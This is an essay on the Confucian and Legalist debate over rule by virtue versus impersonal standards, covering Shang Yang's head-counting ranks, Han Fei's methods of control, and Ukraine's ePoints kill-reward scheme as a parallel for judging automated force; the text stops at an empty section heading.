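# Confucian rule by virtue and Legalist rule by impersonal law as ways of judging automated force

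## What did Confucians and Legalists disagree about?

Confucianism and Legalism are traditions of political thought that took shape in China in the centuries before 221 BCE, when the state of Qin conquered its last rivals and founded the first Chinese empire. Confucians held that a ruler should govern by his own moral example and by ritual, with good men in his offices. Legalists held that he could not count on finding good men, so he should govern by fixed public standards, rewarding people who met them and punishing people who did not. They disagreed about how far government can do without anyone's good judgement. A similar question arises today about weapons that pick their own targets and software that drafts military orders. Few writers have made this comparison, so it rests largely on inference.

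Confucianism and Legalism both responded to the breakdown of the Zhou order, in which kings had presided loosely over aristocratic domains. During the Springs-and-Autumns period (770–453 BCE), states fought each other, nobles fought their lords, and branches of a single lineage fought among themselves. In the Warring States period that followed (453–221 BCE), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*, the surviving states became centralised and the wars between them grew bloodier. Mass infantry armies of peasant conscripts replaced aristocrats in chariots. Iron tools raised harvests, and populations grew. The great hereditary lineages had largely destroyed one another by the end of the fifth century BCE, and men of lesser birth moved into salaried government posts, which they could lose. A ruler now depended on large numbers of officials and soldiers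 who owed him nothing by birth, and he needed ways to get them to serve him and to know whether they had.

### The thinkers and their books

Confucius (traditionally 551–479 BCE) died before the Warring States period began. He was an expert in the ritual and music of the Zhou, held office in his home state of Lu, travelled from court to court looking for a ruler who would listen to him, and ended his career as a teacher. Two later thinkers took his ideas in different directions. Mencius (traditionally 372–289 BCE) argued that people are naturally disposed to compassion and can bring it to maturity through cultivation. Xunzi (died after 238 BCE) emphasized training through ritual and the classics.

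Among the Legalists, Shang Yang (died 338 BCE) was the minister whose reforms made Qin a leading power. Shen Buhai (died 337 BCE) was chancellor of the state of Hán and improved its administration. Historians know very little about Shen Dao (fourth century BCE), and the name may refer to more than one man. Han Fei (died 233 BCE) belonged to the ruling family of Hán and drew on all three. He reportedly died in the custody of the king of Qin, whom he had hoped to serve.

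Confucius did not write the *Analects*, the twenty chapters of sayings and short dialogues that are the best-known source for him. In the first century CE, the historian Ban Gu credited it to his disciples and their pupils, and that account held for most of two thousand years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius*, the classicist Zhu Weizheng mounted an influential challenge to it in 1986, pointing out that no writer before the second century BCE refers to the *Analects* or quotes from it by name. Hunter and Kern (2018) brought the rival datings together in *Confucius and the Analects Revisited*. Robert Eno treats the book as a text that grew by accretion, Michael Hunter treats it as a product of the Western Han dynasty (from 202 BCE), and Paul Goldin sets out the basis for the traditional view. The excavated copies with published dates come from the middle of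 the first century BCE, some four hundred years after Confucius died, though a few of the sayings appear without his name in an older tomb. The dating matters less for a dispute between two bodies of ideas than it would for a biography, but a line in the *Analects* may be younger than the Legalist argument it seems to anticipate.

The *Mencius* consists largely of Mencius's conversations with rulers, pupils and opponents, so he is its central figure but not clearly its author. The *Xunzi* consists mainly of essays, most of which scholars generally accept as Xunzi's own.

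Shang Yang probably wrote some chapters of the *Book of Lord Shang* and his followers wrote others, a few of them more than a century after his death. The scholar Guo Moruo read one chapter as alluding to a campaign fought some eighty years after Shang Yang's death. The book's outlook is still fairly consistent. Shen Buhai's book survives in fewer than three dozen fragments, and Shen Dao's in about 120, including parts of seven of its original forty-two chapters. Only the *Han Feizi* survives with all its chapters, fifty-five in total. Its style varies, which leads some scholars to suspect several authors, while others think Han Fei's style changed as he aged or wrote for different audiences.

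### The vocabulary of the dispute

*De*, a mainly Confucian term usually translated "virtue", is the moral force of a ruler's character, which leads others to follow him without compulsion. Confucius compares it to wind bending grass (*Analects* 12.19). Confucians tied *de* to what is now called legitimacy, meaning that people willingly accept a ruler rather than obeying him out of fear or calculation. Their best-known statement of this is *Analects* 2.3.

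*Li*, or "ritual", covers the shared forms of conduct, from state ceremony to everyday courtesy, that teach people their roles and obligations. When the disciple Zigong proposed no longer using a sheep in a sacrifice, Confucius answered, "though you care about the sheep, I care about the ritual" (3.17). He thought that performing a ritual restrains people's desires and trains their feelings, which is why he could not tolerate ritual without reverence (3.26).

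*Ren* ("benevolence"), the central Confucian virtue, is humane concern for others. In the *Analects*, one mark of *ren* is treating people in the street as one would treat important guests (12.2).

The Legalists' central word is *fa*. It first applied to precision tools such as the T-square, the compass and the set of weights, which people trusted more than the skill of any particular craftsman or merchant. It later came to mean public, impersonal standards in general, including laws, measures and the rules for appointing and promoting officials. Shen Dao gives the example of people who draw lots to divide up horses or fields. They don't suppose that the lots are wiser than they are, but drawing lots keeps private interest out of the division, so nobody has anyone to resent.

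*Shu*, "technique", means the ruler's concealed methods for checking and controlling his officials. One of Han Fei's methods is to "say the opposite of what you mean", which guards against ministers who study the ruler in order to manage him. He thought *shu* worked best when completely hidden, whereas *fa* worked best in full public view. *Shi*, "positional power", is authority that comes from the ruler's position rather than his character. In an army, for example, a company obeys its captain even if a lieutenant is cleverer.

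Textbooks usually credit each of these ideas to one man, *fa* to Shang Yang, *shu* to Shen Buhai and *shi* to Shen Dao, and say that Han Fei combined them. This scheme comes from Han Fei himself. Goldin, in *Persistent Misconceptions about Chinese “Legalism”*, calls part of it "a sophisticated falsification", because Shen Buhai often spoke of *fa* and Shang Yang was as much a military reformer as a legal one. Han Fei's account of his predecessors made him look like the only thinker who had understood everything, and it is hard to check because so much of their work is lost.

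No thinker of the Warring States period called himself a Legalist. Sima Tan, a Han dynasty scholar who died in 110 BCE, seems to have invented the Chinese term, *fajia*, roughly "the house of *fa*", for an essay that ranked six kinds of philosophy and put his own favourite first. He thought the *fajia* "strict" and lacking in kindness because they judged kin and stranger, noble and commoner, by one standard, but he thought nobody could improve on the way they distinguished one office from another. About a century later, the imperial librarian Liu Xiang listed ten books under the term in his catalogue. Confucians and Mohists (followers of the philosopher Mozi), by contrast, had teachers, pupils and names they used for themselves.

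The English word "Legalism" is also misleading, because *fa* means more than law. The ordinary early word for penal law was *xing*, which also meant punishment. When Han Fei advises a ruler to let *fa* choose his men and weigh their merit, he means something closer to a personnel system than a legal code. Even in the eleventh century CE, a government scheme for lending money was called a *fa*. Goldin guesses that early Western scholars of China, many of them missionaries, borrowed "legalism" from Christian theology, where it was a term of abuse for people who expected to reach salvation by obeying rules.

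He would abolish the label, partly because the books under it disagree with one another. The *Guanzi*, a large collection that later cataloguers moved under the *fajia* heading, contains a chapter that a Confucian could have agreed with. It describes ritual, righteousness, probity and shame as the four cords holding up the state, and says that laws and punishments are not enough to overawe people. Still, "Legalist" remains the usual English name, and it does little harm if readers take it to mean "people who wanted government by standards" and don't think of lawyers.

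### Rule by standards and rule by men

Early in the twentieth century the reformer and scholar Liang Qichao (1873–1929) summed up the dispute in two phrases that are still used. The Legalists stood for *fazhi*, rule by *fa*, and the Confucians for *renzhi*, rule by men. "Men" here means people whose training has made them fit to hold power, not just anyone who holds it.

Confucians and Legalists disagreed most clearly about how a ruler should fill an office. In the Confucian model, he listens to educated opinion and appoints someone known for moral worth, because a man's peers are the ones who can judge his character. The *Book of Lord Shang* replies that the people who vouch for the worthy man are his partisans, so they naturally approve of him. A ruler who appoints on reputation will therefore get men who are good at acquiring reputations. Legalists wanted to promote officials on results,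 so that generals rose from the ranks and chancellors from local posts, and to keep the ruler's own impressions out of the decision. The Legalist objection is serious even if good men exist, because it assumes only that a ruler cannot reliably tell them from imitators.

They also disagreed about whether rulers should imitate the past. Confucians took the sage kings of antiquity as models. Shang Yang asked which of the great rulers of old to copy, since they had not copied each other. Han Fei argued that population grows faster than goods. For example, a man who has five children, each with five of their own, has twenty-five grandchildren while he is still alive. When people were few and goods plentiful, he said, moral persuasion could keep order, but now that people had to compete, only coercion could. His arithmetic is crude, but the argument let Legalists accept that government by moral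 example had once worked and still deny that it was any use to a ruler of their own day.

Liang's phrase caused some confusion, because *fazhi* is also the modern Chinese term for the Western "rule of law". The two ideas are partly alike. The Legalists wanted laws that everyone could know, down to the lowest commoner, and that applied to everyone alike, and they urged the ruler to follow them himself. But the rule of law, as most people now understand it, means that law binds the government and that someone other than the ruler can hold him to it. In the Legalist scheme the ruler makes the *fa* and may change it, and ought to when circumstances demand. He makes the final decisions and controls reward and punishment, the "two handles" of Han Fei's theory. His advisers can only warn him that acting on whim will ruin him. He also keeps his *shu* secret, while the *fa* is published.

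Confucians and Legalists had much in common, which is partly why they could argue so closely. Both supported monarchy. Thinkers of nearly every school believed that peace required a single ruler, and most had concluded that the wars would end only when one state united "All-under-Heaven", the whole of the known civilised world. Shen Dao held that the Son of Heaven exists for the sake of All-under-Heaven rather than the reverse, a view that fit well with Confucian thought. Neither side expected much from hereditary succession, which seldom produced a brilliant king.

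Like the Legalists, the Confucian Xunzi thought that people without training are selfish and covetous, and he is traditionally said to have taught the Legalist Han Fei. But Xunzi believed that study and ritual could make at least some people, the "noble men" of Confucian theory, better than their first impulses, and that these people should be put in charge. The Legalists thought selfishness was for practical purposes permanent, and useful if handled properly. Shen Dao even advised against employing anyone who would not act in his own interest, presumably because rewards would not motivate such a person.

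### Autonomous weapons and algorithmic command

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A simple example is a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it. Algorithmic command is the use of software to propose, rank or issue military decisions, such as target lists and orders. An army can have either without the other. For example, software may rank the targets while a human crew does all the firing.

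## How did Shang Yang use rewards and punishments to make an army?

Shang Yang came to Qin after its ruler, Lord Xiao (reigned 361–338 BCE), invited foreign advisers to propose ways of strengthening the state. In 359 BCE he won the lord over in a debate with conservative opponents, and he then ran the government for about twenty years. Like its rivals, Qin relied on peasant conscripts who had good reasons to run away. It also needed them in the fields, because an army without grain could not campaign for long.

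Shang Yang and his followers wanted to arrange the state so that an ordinary man, working out what was best for himself, would choose to farm hard and fight hard. Their method, set out in the *Book of Lord Shang*, does not rely on brave soldiers or gifted officers.

### Why selfish people are easy to govern

Chapter 9 of the *Book of Lord Shang* states, "Human beings have likes and dislikes; hence the people can be ruled." People like ranks and salaries and dislike punishment, so a ruler who controls both can get them to do whatever he wants.

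In *Shang Yang and The Book of Lord Shang*, the historian Yuri Pines (2024) identifies two desires on which Shang Yang's system mainly relied. One is for material benefit (*li*), and the other is for a "name" (*ming*), which covers both reputation and social status. Either can outweigh strong opposing motives. Criminals accept disgrace and danger for the sake of benefit, while some poor gentlemen of earlier times went cold and hungry and wrecked their health for the sake of a name. Earlier thinkers had usually attributed the desire for a name to the elite, but Shang Yang's followers thought everybody felt it. This mattered for an army because a soldier who died could not use his wages, but a peasant might still risk death for a status that his children would keep.

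The ruler therefore ties benefit to farming and name to war. People find farming "bitter" and war "dangerous", and they will do both only if they cannot get what they want more easily elsewhere. Much of the book is about closing those other routes. Chapter 2 lists twenty measures for driving people onto the land. One taxes rich households by the number of mouths they feed, so that nobles stop sheltering idle dependants from farm work. Chapter 22 recommends keeping food expensive and taxing markets heavily until merchants and craftsmen give up and farm. The book is just as hostile to scholars who win posts through learning and clever talk.

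Pines considers the Legalists' hostility to trade and craftwork poor economics, and Qin's policymakers eventually gave up trying to suppress commerce, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the hostility follows from the theory, because far fewer men would risk their lives for a promotion if they could get rich by selling cloth or gain office by arguing well.

### The ranks of merit

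Shang Yang mainly used a system of twenty ranks (fewer at first), which replaced the old aristocratic ones. Most men could rise through it, whatever their birth or wealth. They earned the eight lowest ranks by military achievement, above all by cutting off the heads of enemy soldiers, or bought them with grain. Each rank brought privileges, such as the right to farm a certain amount of land, to receive slaves to help work it, and to buy off certain punishments. Successful men could move on to posts in the army or the civil administration. Chapter 19 of the Book of Lord Shang even allows one tree on a man's grave for each degree of rank.

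A rank-holder could name one heir, who normally received a rank one or two steps lower, so each generation had to earn promotion to keep the family's rank. Excavated legal and administrative documents from Qin and the early Han confirm this. If a soldier died in action, however, his heir received his full rank.

The ladder of ranks suited war better than farming. Shang Yang's followers also talked of granting ranks for high grain yields, but they never explained how this would work. Pines suggests that harvests varied too much to set a fixed amount of grain per rank, whereas officials could count the enemy heads that soldiers took. A ruler who wants to reward people without judging their characters needs something he can count, and many useful things are hard to count.

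### Punishment without upright officials

Rewards motivate brave men, but a frightened man may choose safety over a rank. According to chapter 4, "Use punishments to handle cowards: they will surely become brave." Punishments were to be heavy even for small offences, and one passage extends them to offences that someone is only "about to" commit. They were to apply equally to everyone, from chancellors and generals to commoners, with no reduction for past services. But Qin law let rank-holders redeem some punishments.

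For Shang Yang, the certainty of punishment mattered as much as its severity, and he pursued certainty through mutual liability. In a serious case the state punished the offender's relatives, neighbours and superiors along with him, so they all had a reason to watch and report him. The same method covered officials. An official who failed to enforce the law was to be put to death, and the punishment was to extend to three degrees of his family. A colleague who denounced him would escape punishment and take over his office, rank, fields and salary. Even a greedy official therefore had a reason to report his colleagues, so the state did not have to rely on honest officials to police the others.

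Shang Yang's followers defended the harshness with the idea of "eradicating punishments with punishments". They argued that if penalties are heavy and offenders are sure to be caught, nobody will dare to break the law, and in the end the state will have nobody to punish. Chapter 18 justifies war and killing in the same way, as means of ending war and killing. Even the historian Sima Qian, who thought Shang Yang a man of little kindness, acknowledged that the people of Qin became law-abiding. A weakness of the argument is that it is hard to refute in practice, because if crime continues, a ruler can always conclude that the penalties were not yet heavy enough. The theory also assumes that people are able to keep the rules, but a soldier may be unable to stop the man beside him from running.

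The chapters of the Book of Lord Shang differ on the right mixture of rewards and punishments. Some recommend a balance, chapter 4 proposes nine punishments for each reward, and one passage in chapter 18 rejects rewards altogether. Every version requires the state to be able to find people. Officials were to register men and women at birth and strike them off at death, so that a deserter could not hide in a village. In chapter 18's description of a strong state, families send their men to war with the words "Do not come back without achievements!" and warn that if a man breaks military law, both he and his family will die.

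Pines notes how little patriotism this involved. The writers did not glorify fighting or dehumanise the enemy, and they did not mind if people went on hating war. Their "teaching" consisted mainly of making it obvious that the army was the only way to wealth and status.

### The rules of chapter 19

The detailed rules are in chapter 19, "Within the Borders", which dates from Shang Yang's lifetime or a little later and contains the earliest description of the ranks. In *Uma “Guerra Total”?*, an article on the book's military thought, Pines (2020) interprets the main rules as follows.

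Soldiers fight in registered squads of five. If one man flees, the state punishes the other four unless they can take an enemy head. Every fifty men have a platoon leader, and every hundred have a centurion. These officers may not take heads, but each rises one rank when their unit meets its quota of 33. An army's quota is 8,000 heads when it storms a besieged town and 2,000 in an open battle.

A soldier who takes the head of one armoured enemy gains one rank, one *qing* of land (about 4.6 hectares), nine *mu* (about 0.4 hectares) for his house plot, and one retainer. The retainer, a man without rank, works for the soldier six days a month in peacetime and follows him on campaign.

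The text is badly damaged, and translators disagree about it. In J. J. L. Duyvendak's older English translation, which accompanies the Chinese Text Project's *Within the Borders*, if one man in a squad of five is *killed*, the other four are beheaded, and so are officers whose units fail. Translators disagree partly because a single character differs between Chinese editions. In one, officers "must" take heads, while in the text Pines follows they "may not". Pines's reading makes better military sense. Under Duyvendak's, the army could lose five men each time one was killed, and officers would be executed because their men failed to collect heads.

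### A squad in battle

Suppose a squad of five belongs to a company of a hundred men in an open battle. The events and the number of heads taken are invented, but the rules follow Pines's reading.

The youngest man in the squad bolts at the first charge. The other four now face punishment, which they can escape only by going forward. One of them, a farmer, takes a head, which clears all four. The chapter doesn't make clear whether the same head also earns the farmer a rank. Later the farmer's neighbour takes a second head, which earns him a rank, the land and the retainer. A third man, who had reached the second rank in an earlier campaign, dies in the fighting, and his son inherits that rank. If the father had died at home, the son would have received the first rank at best. The last man survives and gains nothing. The deserter cannot safely go home, because the authorities there have his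 name.

By evening the company has taken 33 heads. If the quota applies to the company, which the damaged text leaves uncertain, the centurion and both platoon leaders rise a rank. With 32 heads the three officers would have got nothing, although the men who took those heads would still have been rewarded. An officer whose company has 32 heads late in the day therefore has a strong reason to press for one more, whether or not it helps to win the battle.

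After a battle, the army displays the heads its soldiers have taken and checks them for three days. If the general has no doubts, he confirms the soldiers' ranks. Their home county must then grant the ranks within three days. If it doesn't, its four subcommandants lose their posts, and its commandant and assistant magistrate pay fines.

Pines suspects that the larger quota for sieges gave soldiers a reason to behead civilians, who had nowhere to run once a town had fallen. He thinks the three-day display of heads was probably meant to prevent this, as well as to stop men claiming ranks they had not earned. It is doubtful how well this could have worked, since a severed head doesn't show whether its owner had been wearing armour. Someone still had to decide whether each head was a soldier's, and the system depended on that person being careful and honest.

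### What counting heads left out

In the chapter's even more bureaucratic account of a siege, an official measures the wall, the commandant assigns each unit a stretch of it, and everyone works to a deadline. The first unit inside is rated best and the last worst, and a unit that comes last twice is dismissed. Eighteen sappers, volunteers where possible, dig under each side of the town, and each gains a rank if five of the team break in. Any who shrink from death have their faces tattooed and their noses cut off beneath the wall, in front of a crowd of soldiers. The general watches the siege from a wooden platform.

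Pines remarks that this general seems busier calculating rewards and punishments than running the attack, and elsewhere calls the picture naive. This may be partly because the chapter is a set of rules about rank, and other chapters deal with command and defence. Still, the assault it describes depends on numbers and motivation, and leaves very little room for a commander who notices that the plan is failing.

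Han Fei made a different complaint in chapter 43 of the *Han Feizi*. Under Shang Yang's law, he wrote, a man who took one head and wanted an office received a post with a salary of fifty measures of grain, and two heads earned a post worth a hundred. He compared this to a law that made head-takers doctors and carpenters. Houses would not get built and patients would not recover, because those jobs need skills that a good fighter may not have. Governing, he argued, needs intelligence, and taking heads shows only courage and strength.

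Han Fei, also a Legalist, objected to Shang Yang's practice of rewarding soldiers with office for the heads they took. He accepted rewarding results, but thought that results in one job were poor evidence of fitness for another. He also had an interest in promoting his own speciality, the control of officials, on which the *Book of Lord Shang* has some advice but much less than the *Han Feizi*. Even so, his point seems right, since courage is a good reason to give a man land but not to make him a magistrate.

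The ranks also could not solve the problem of long wars. In the Changping campaign of 262–260 BCE, Qin defeated the state of Zhao and supposedly slaughtered an army of 400,000, but Qin was too exhausted to take Zhao's capital, and the campaign that followed ended in defeat. A later follower of Shang Yang responded in chapter 15 with a plan to attract immigrants from neighbouring states by exempting them from military service and, for three generations, from taxes. They would farm while the native people of Qin fought, which meant giving up the idea of making every man both farmer and soldier. Historians don't know whether Qin adopted the plan. Qin still conquered all its rivals, but its empire collapsed within fifteen years.

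### Ukraine's ePoints

Ukraine also rewards its soldiers for confirmed kills. Since August 2024, military units in its ePoints scheme have earned points for hitting Russian soldiers and equipment, and can spend the points in an online government marketplace. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos. The Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), by Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches law at West Point, collects the point values that news organisations had reported by late 2025.

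| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | 8 |
| Soldier killed | 12 |
| Drone operator wounded | 15 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Mobile rocket system destroyed | up to 70 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 |

A basic attack drone cost 1.3 points and a heavy "Vampire" drone 43. Killing one infantryman therefore earned enough points for nine basic drones, and killing four earned enough for a Vampire. One drone unit reportedly spent about 25,000 points earned in May 2025 on 600 Vampires.

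Point values are now secret. *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a *Washington Post* article that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* republished in May 2026, reports that officials doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier in autumn 2025, so the 12 points may already include the increase. Drone pilots were worth twice as many points as infantrymen. The scheme had also grown a great deal. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that it delivered more than 181,000 drones and other items, worth about 14 billion hryvnia, in the early months of 2026, and that about 95% of Ukraine's drone units used it. The defence ministry has since extended it to snipers, mobile air-defence crews and army aviation, and added extra points for innovative uses of unmanned systems.

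Officials defend the scheme in terms Shang Yang would have recognised. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, praised its "clear incentives" and "fair rewards" in the ministry's *Updated e-Points system*. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency behind the scheme, told reporters, "The more you destroy, the more you receive." He said the points value of soldiers was higher because Russia had pulled its equipment back and was sending small groups of infantry forward. The scheme also directs scarce equipment to the units that use it best, and it supplements the ordinary supply system.

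The legal objection concerns outlawry, an old term for declaring enemies to be outside the law's protection and inviting people to kill them. Alcala concludes that ePoints does not amount to outlawry, because it rewards attacks that are already lawful and doesn't tell soldiers to refuse surrenders. The main treaties on the law of war don't mention outlawry, and the US manual dropped the word in 2015. The British manual is a bigger problem for ePoints, since it forbids rewards for killing or wounding enemies in general, or a class of them such as officers. Giving more points for drone operators looks a lot like that. However, units in 2025 earned ten times as many points for a prisoner as for a dead infantryman, so the scheme at least encouraged them to take surrenders where they could, an incentive Qin's soldiers did not have.

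The moral worry is that the points may change the people who earn them. A Ukrainian prosecutor said the country wanted its soldiers to come home "as human beings, not as killing machines". Alcala adds that rewards could sway soldiers in doubtful cases. In a video that a unit submitted for points in April 2026, a Russian soldier throws his hands above his head as the drone reaches him, then starts to run. *The Washington Post*'s reporters took this for panic, and they were probably right, but a pilot has a second or two to decide whether a soldier is surrendering and knows how many points a hit earns. Alcala also notes that the footage could help prosecutors if a unit did commit a crime.

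Alcala does not mention Shang Yang, and the likeness to Qin is an inference from the two sets of rules. Both set a fixed reward for a result, whether or not they publish it, require proof, and reward whoever achieved the result regardless of character. Both also tempt commanders to treat the count as the aim. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level". The military analyst Michael Kofman has said that killing infantry will not be enough to win the war.

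Qin's system and Ukraine's differ in who gets the reward and what it is. Qin gave a man land, a servant and higher social rank, some of which he could pass on to his son, while Ukraine's ePoints get a soldier's unit more drones. No soldier gains personal rank through ePoints, and nobody's family suffers if a unit earns nothing. Russia's cash bonuses, such as a reported $2,400 for destroying a helicopter, are closer to Qin's system because they go to soldiers, though the reported ones are for destroying equipment, not killing men. Han Fei's complaint also has much less force against Ukraine's scheme, because it makes sense to send more drones to a unit that is good at hitting targets with them.

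Somebody still has to set the rewards. When Russian tactics changed, officials in Kyiv had to notice, decide that infantry now mattered more than tanks as targets, and change the list of rewards.

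## How did Han Fei mean to rule without relying on good judgement?

Shang Yang's rewards worked best on soldiers, because an officer could count what they had done. Han Fei, writing about a century later, worried more about whether the ruler could trust his officers and other officials. A state now had hundreds of offices, and the men who filled them told the ruler most of what he knew about harvests, battles and each other. Han Fei thought no more than ten honest men were available for all these posts (chapter 49). He assumed the rest would serve their own interests, and that some would take the throne if they saw a chance.

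Han Fei did not expect much of the ruler either, because rulers inherited their position. Much of the *Han Feizi* is therefore instructions for an ordinary man surrounded by cleverer people. Han Fei tells him to stop forming opinions of his ministers and to compare what they promised with what they did.

### Measuring instead of judging

In chapter 6 Han Fei compares *fa*, or law, to a craftsman's tools. A skilled carpenter can judge a straight line by eye, he writes, but still uses a rule, and a wise ruler should likewise use the law. With a plumb line and a level, a poor carpenter can cut a straight edge and a good one can't pass off a crooked plank. A plumb line does not bend to suit the wood, and Han Fei wanted the law applied as strictly to a chief minister as to a peasant.

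Han Fei argues that a ruler should not rely on his own observation to supervise his officials. If he tried to check every office himself, he would run out of time. His checking would also lead his subordinates to dress up what he looked at, embellish what he listened to, and bury him in speeches if he tried to think a question through. In chapter 27, as Pines notes in *Submerged by Absolute Power* (2013), Han Fei warns the ruler against "relying on his heart".

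For this to work, the standards must be public, so officials should write them down, keep them in government offices and make them known throughout the country (chapter 38). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *fa* in this sense as the common rules of a game that every player should absorb.

Han Fei also required a single set of rules. His example comes from chapter 43 of the *Han Feizi 韓非子* (original text at Chinese Notes). The state of Hán was formed when three ministerial families divided the old state of Jin. Its rulers issued new laws without withdrawing Jin's old ones, so people cited whichever set suited them. Shen Buhai advised the ruler of Hán on technique for seventeen years, but according to Han Fei the state still failed to dominate its rivals because nobody had put the laws in order.

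The rest of Han Fei's system tries to repair a weakness in the comparison with tools, which is that officials, unlike wood, try to look straight.

### The two handles

Han Fei says the ruler must himself use the "two handles" of punishment, meaning mutilation and death, and favour, meaning honours and rewards (chapter 7). He compares the ruler to a tiger, which overpowers a dog with its claws and teeth but would be overpowered if it lent them to the dog.

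He tells a story about the loss of each handle. Tian Chang, a minister in the state of Qi, asked his duke for titles and stipends and passed them on to other ministers. He also used an oversized measure to give grain to the common people but, according to tradition, the standard one to collect it as tax. In 481 BCE he assassinated the duke. In Song, a minister called Zihan told his ruler that people love gifts and hate punishments, so the ruler should hand out the gifts and leave the punishments to Zihan. The ruler agreed and ended up afraid of him. Goldin, in his *Introduction* (2013) to a volume of essays on Han Fei, knows of no other source for this bargain, so it may be a parable.

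Han Fei thought Tian Chang's generosity was as dangerous as Zihan's offer, because people become loyal to whoever feeds them. A ruler would probably have been slower to see that danger. In chapter 6 Han Fei forbids ministers to hand out favours, even when the law allows it. In chapter 17 he advises keeping forced labour light, since overworked people turn to local magnates who can get them exempted. Goldin points out that this is an argument about the ruler's safety. The people's misery matters in it only because an ambitious man could use it.

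Han Fei probably exaggerated the threat that subordinates posed to rulers. According to a count that Pines cites, subordinates murdered only six rulers in the Warring States period, compared with well over fifty in the preceding Springs-and-Autumns period. Pines suspects that Han Fei was trying to frighten rulers into trusting him.

### Promises and results

The ruler still has to know which handle to use on whom, and his test is *xingming*, "performance and title". Watson explains in *Han Feizi* that the term came from thinkers interested in how names fit things, and that Han Fei applied it to politics. A man's "title" covers his office, its duties and any proposal he has made, and his "performance" is what he then does.

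Goldin gives the example of a bridge that needs repair. Han Fei's ruler waits until somebody offers to do the work at a certain cost and by a certain date. He gives that man the task, and when the time is up he compares the bridge with the offer. If he looked instead for the minister who knew most about bridges, every minister who wanted the job would pose as an expert. Goldin likens Han Fei's method to a modern call for bids. Ministers will promise a lot to win the job, but they will be wary of promising more than they can deliver.

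Suppose a minister offers to repair a bridge in six months for a thousand measures of grain (the figures are invented). If he takes eight months, the ruler punishes him. If he finishes in four months for six hundred measures, the ruler punishes him too. Han Fei says only that the mismatch between promise and result is too serious a fault for a great accomplishment to outweigh. He doesn't spell out a reason, but a sensible one is that if the ruler rewarded ministers for exceeding their promises, every minister would promise very little, and the ruler couldn't learn from the promises what was possible.

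With *xingming*, a ruler who knows nothing about bridges can manage a man who does. But the ruler also leaves his ministers to decide what needs doing. Goldin notes that a government run this way may neglect any problem whose solution profits no minister, and gives overfishing and global warming as modern examples. Han Fei doesn't seem to have thought of this objection.

### The keeper of the hat

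The best-known illustration of *xingming* concerns Marquis Zhao of Hán (reigned 362–333 BCE), the ruler whom Shen Buhai served. The marquis got drunk and fell asleep. The keeper of the royal hat saw that he was cold and laid a robe over him. When the marquis woke he was pleased, and asked who had covered him. After he was told, he punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his duty and the keeper of the hat for doing someone else's job.

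Han Fei doesn't say what the punishments were, but a few lines later he writes that a minister whose words don't match his actions should be punished and that one who oversteps his office should die.

Han Fei chose a case in which nobody came to harm and the lord was grateful, which makes the rule look as unreasonable as it could. He says the marquis disliked the cold but thought it less dangerous than officials doing each other's jobs. Han Fei worries that officials will form cliques. If the keeper of the hat quietly covers for the keeper of the robe, the marquis never finds out that the keeper of the robe neglects his work, and one official owes the other a favour.

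The marquis's gratitude was also a danger, because an ambitious courtier would choose a moment like this to be kind too, and the marquis could not tell whether the keeper of the hat was sincere or ambitious. He kept his feelings out of the decision by punishing the man even though he was pleased with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a chapter of the *Guanzi* goes further, urging the ruler to execute a minister for any unauthorised action, even a successful one, and to pardon ministers who fail while strictly obeying orders.

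Under this rule a ruler might catch a chill, which does little harm, but the rule would also stop the keeper of the hat from putting out a fire among the robes. It works only if somebody has foreseen every job and assigned it to an office, and Han Fei seems to have known that some work doesn't fit this pattern. In chapter 6 he tells the ruler to find men with "the judgment to weigh issues properly" and put them in charge of foreign affairs. He does not explain how a ruler who must not judge men for himself should recognise them.

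### Checking in secret

Han Fei thought that *fa* (law) alone could not control ministers, and Qin was his evidence. Shang Yang's laws had made the state rich and its army strong, he writes in chapter 43, but its later rulers had no *shu*, the technique for detecting treachery, so their ministers took the gains for themselves. One chief minister marched past two neighbouring states to attack Qi for five years, which gained Qin no land but built up his own estate at Tao. Another attacked Hán for eight years and came away with an estate at Runan. When Qin won a battle its great ministers rose, and when it gained land they acquired private domains. Asked whether *fa* or *shu* matters more, Han Fei answers that a ruler needs both, just as a person needs both food and clothing to survive a hard winter.

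*Shu* includes ordinary management, such as giving people defined duties and checking whether they perform them. Han Fei adds much concealment. In chapter 5 he advises, "See but do not appear to see; listen but do not seem to listen." The ruler should put one man in each office and not let officials talk to one another. He should speak last, and sit through their proposals as though he were drunk. He should not correct a minister or argue with him, so that he can hold the man's own words against him later. In chapter 34, as Goldin notes, Han Fei advises the ruler to sleep alone, in case he mutters his plans in a dream.

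This secrecy is hard to reconcile with a system built on public rules. Some of it does no harm to *fa*. A tax office can publish the tax rules without saying whose accounts it will inspect. But in chapter 30 Han Fei also recommends that the ruler "issue confusing edicts" to see how people react. An official who receives a strange order then can't tell whether it is real or a test, so he will start trying to guess what the ruler really wants, which is the habit that *fa* was supposed to end.

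According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Song Hongbing thinks Han Fei accepted the friction because he saw that court politics was too dirty for fair and open rules. That may be so, but Han Fei then denies fair treatment to the officials who must apply the fair rules to everyone else.

Secrecy also doesn't solve a more basic problem that Pines raises. A ruler who compares promises with results needs reliable reports of the results, but only the ministers and attendants he has learned to distrust can provide them. Even Marquis Zhao learned who had covered him by asking his attendants. Two chapters later, Han Fei warns that ministers bribe the ruler's attendants with gold and jewels.

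In chapter 6, Han Fei writes that the kings of old relied on law, and that men a thousand miles away did not dare to say anything they would not have said in the king's presence. He does not say who would have reported them to the king if they had. Pines calls the talk of laws and methods "a smokescreen" and thinks Han Fei's real aim was to keep the ruler from interfering.

### The king who liked slim waists

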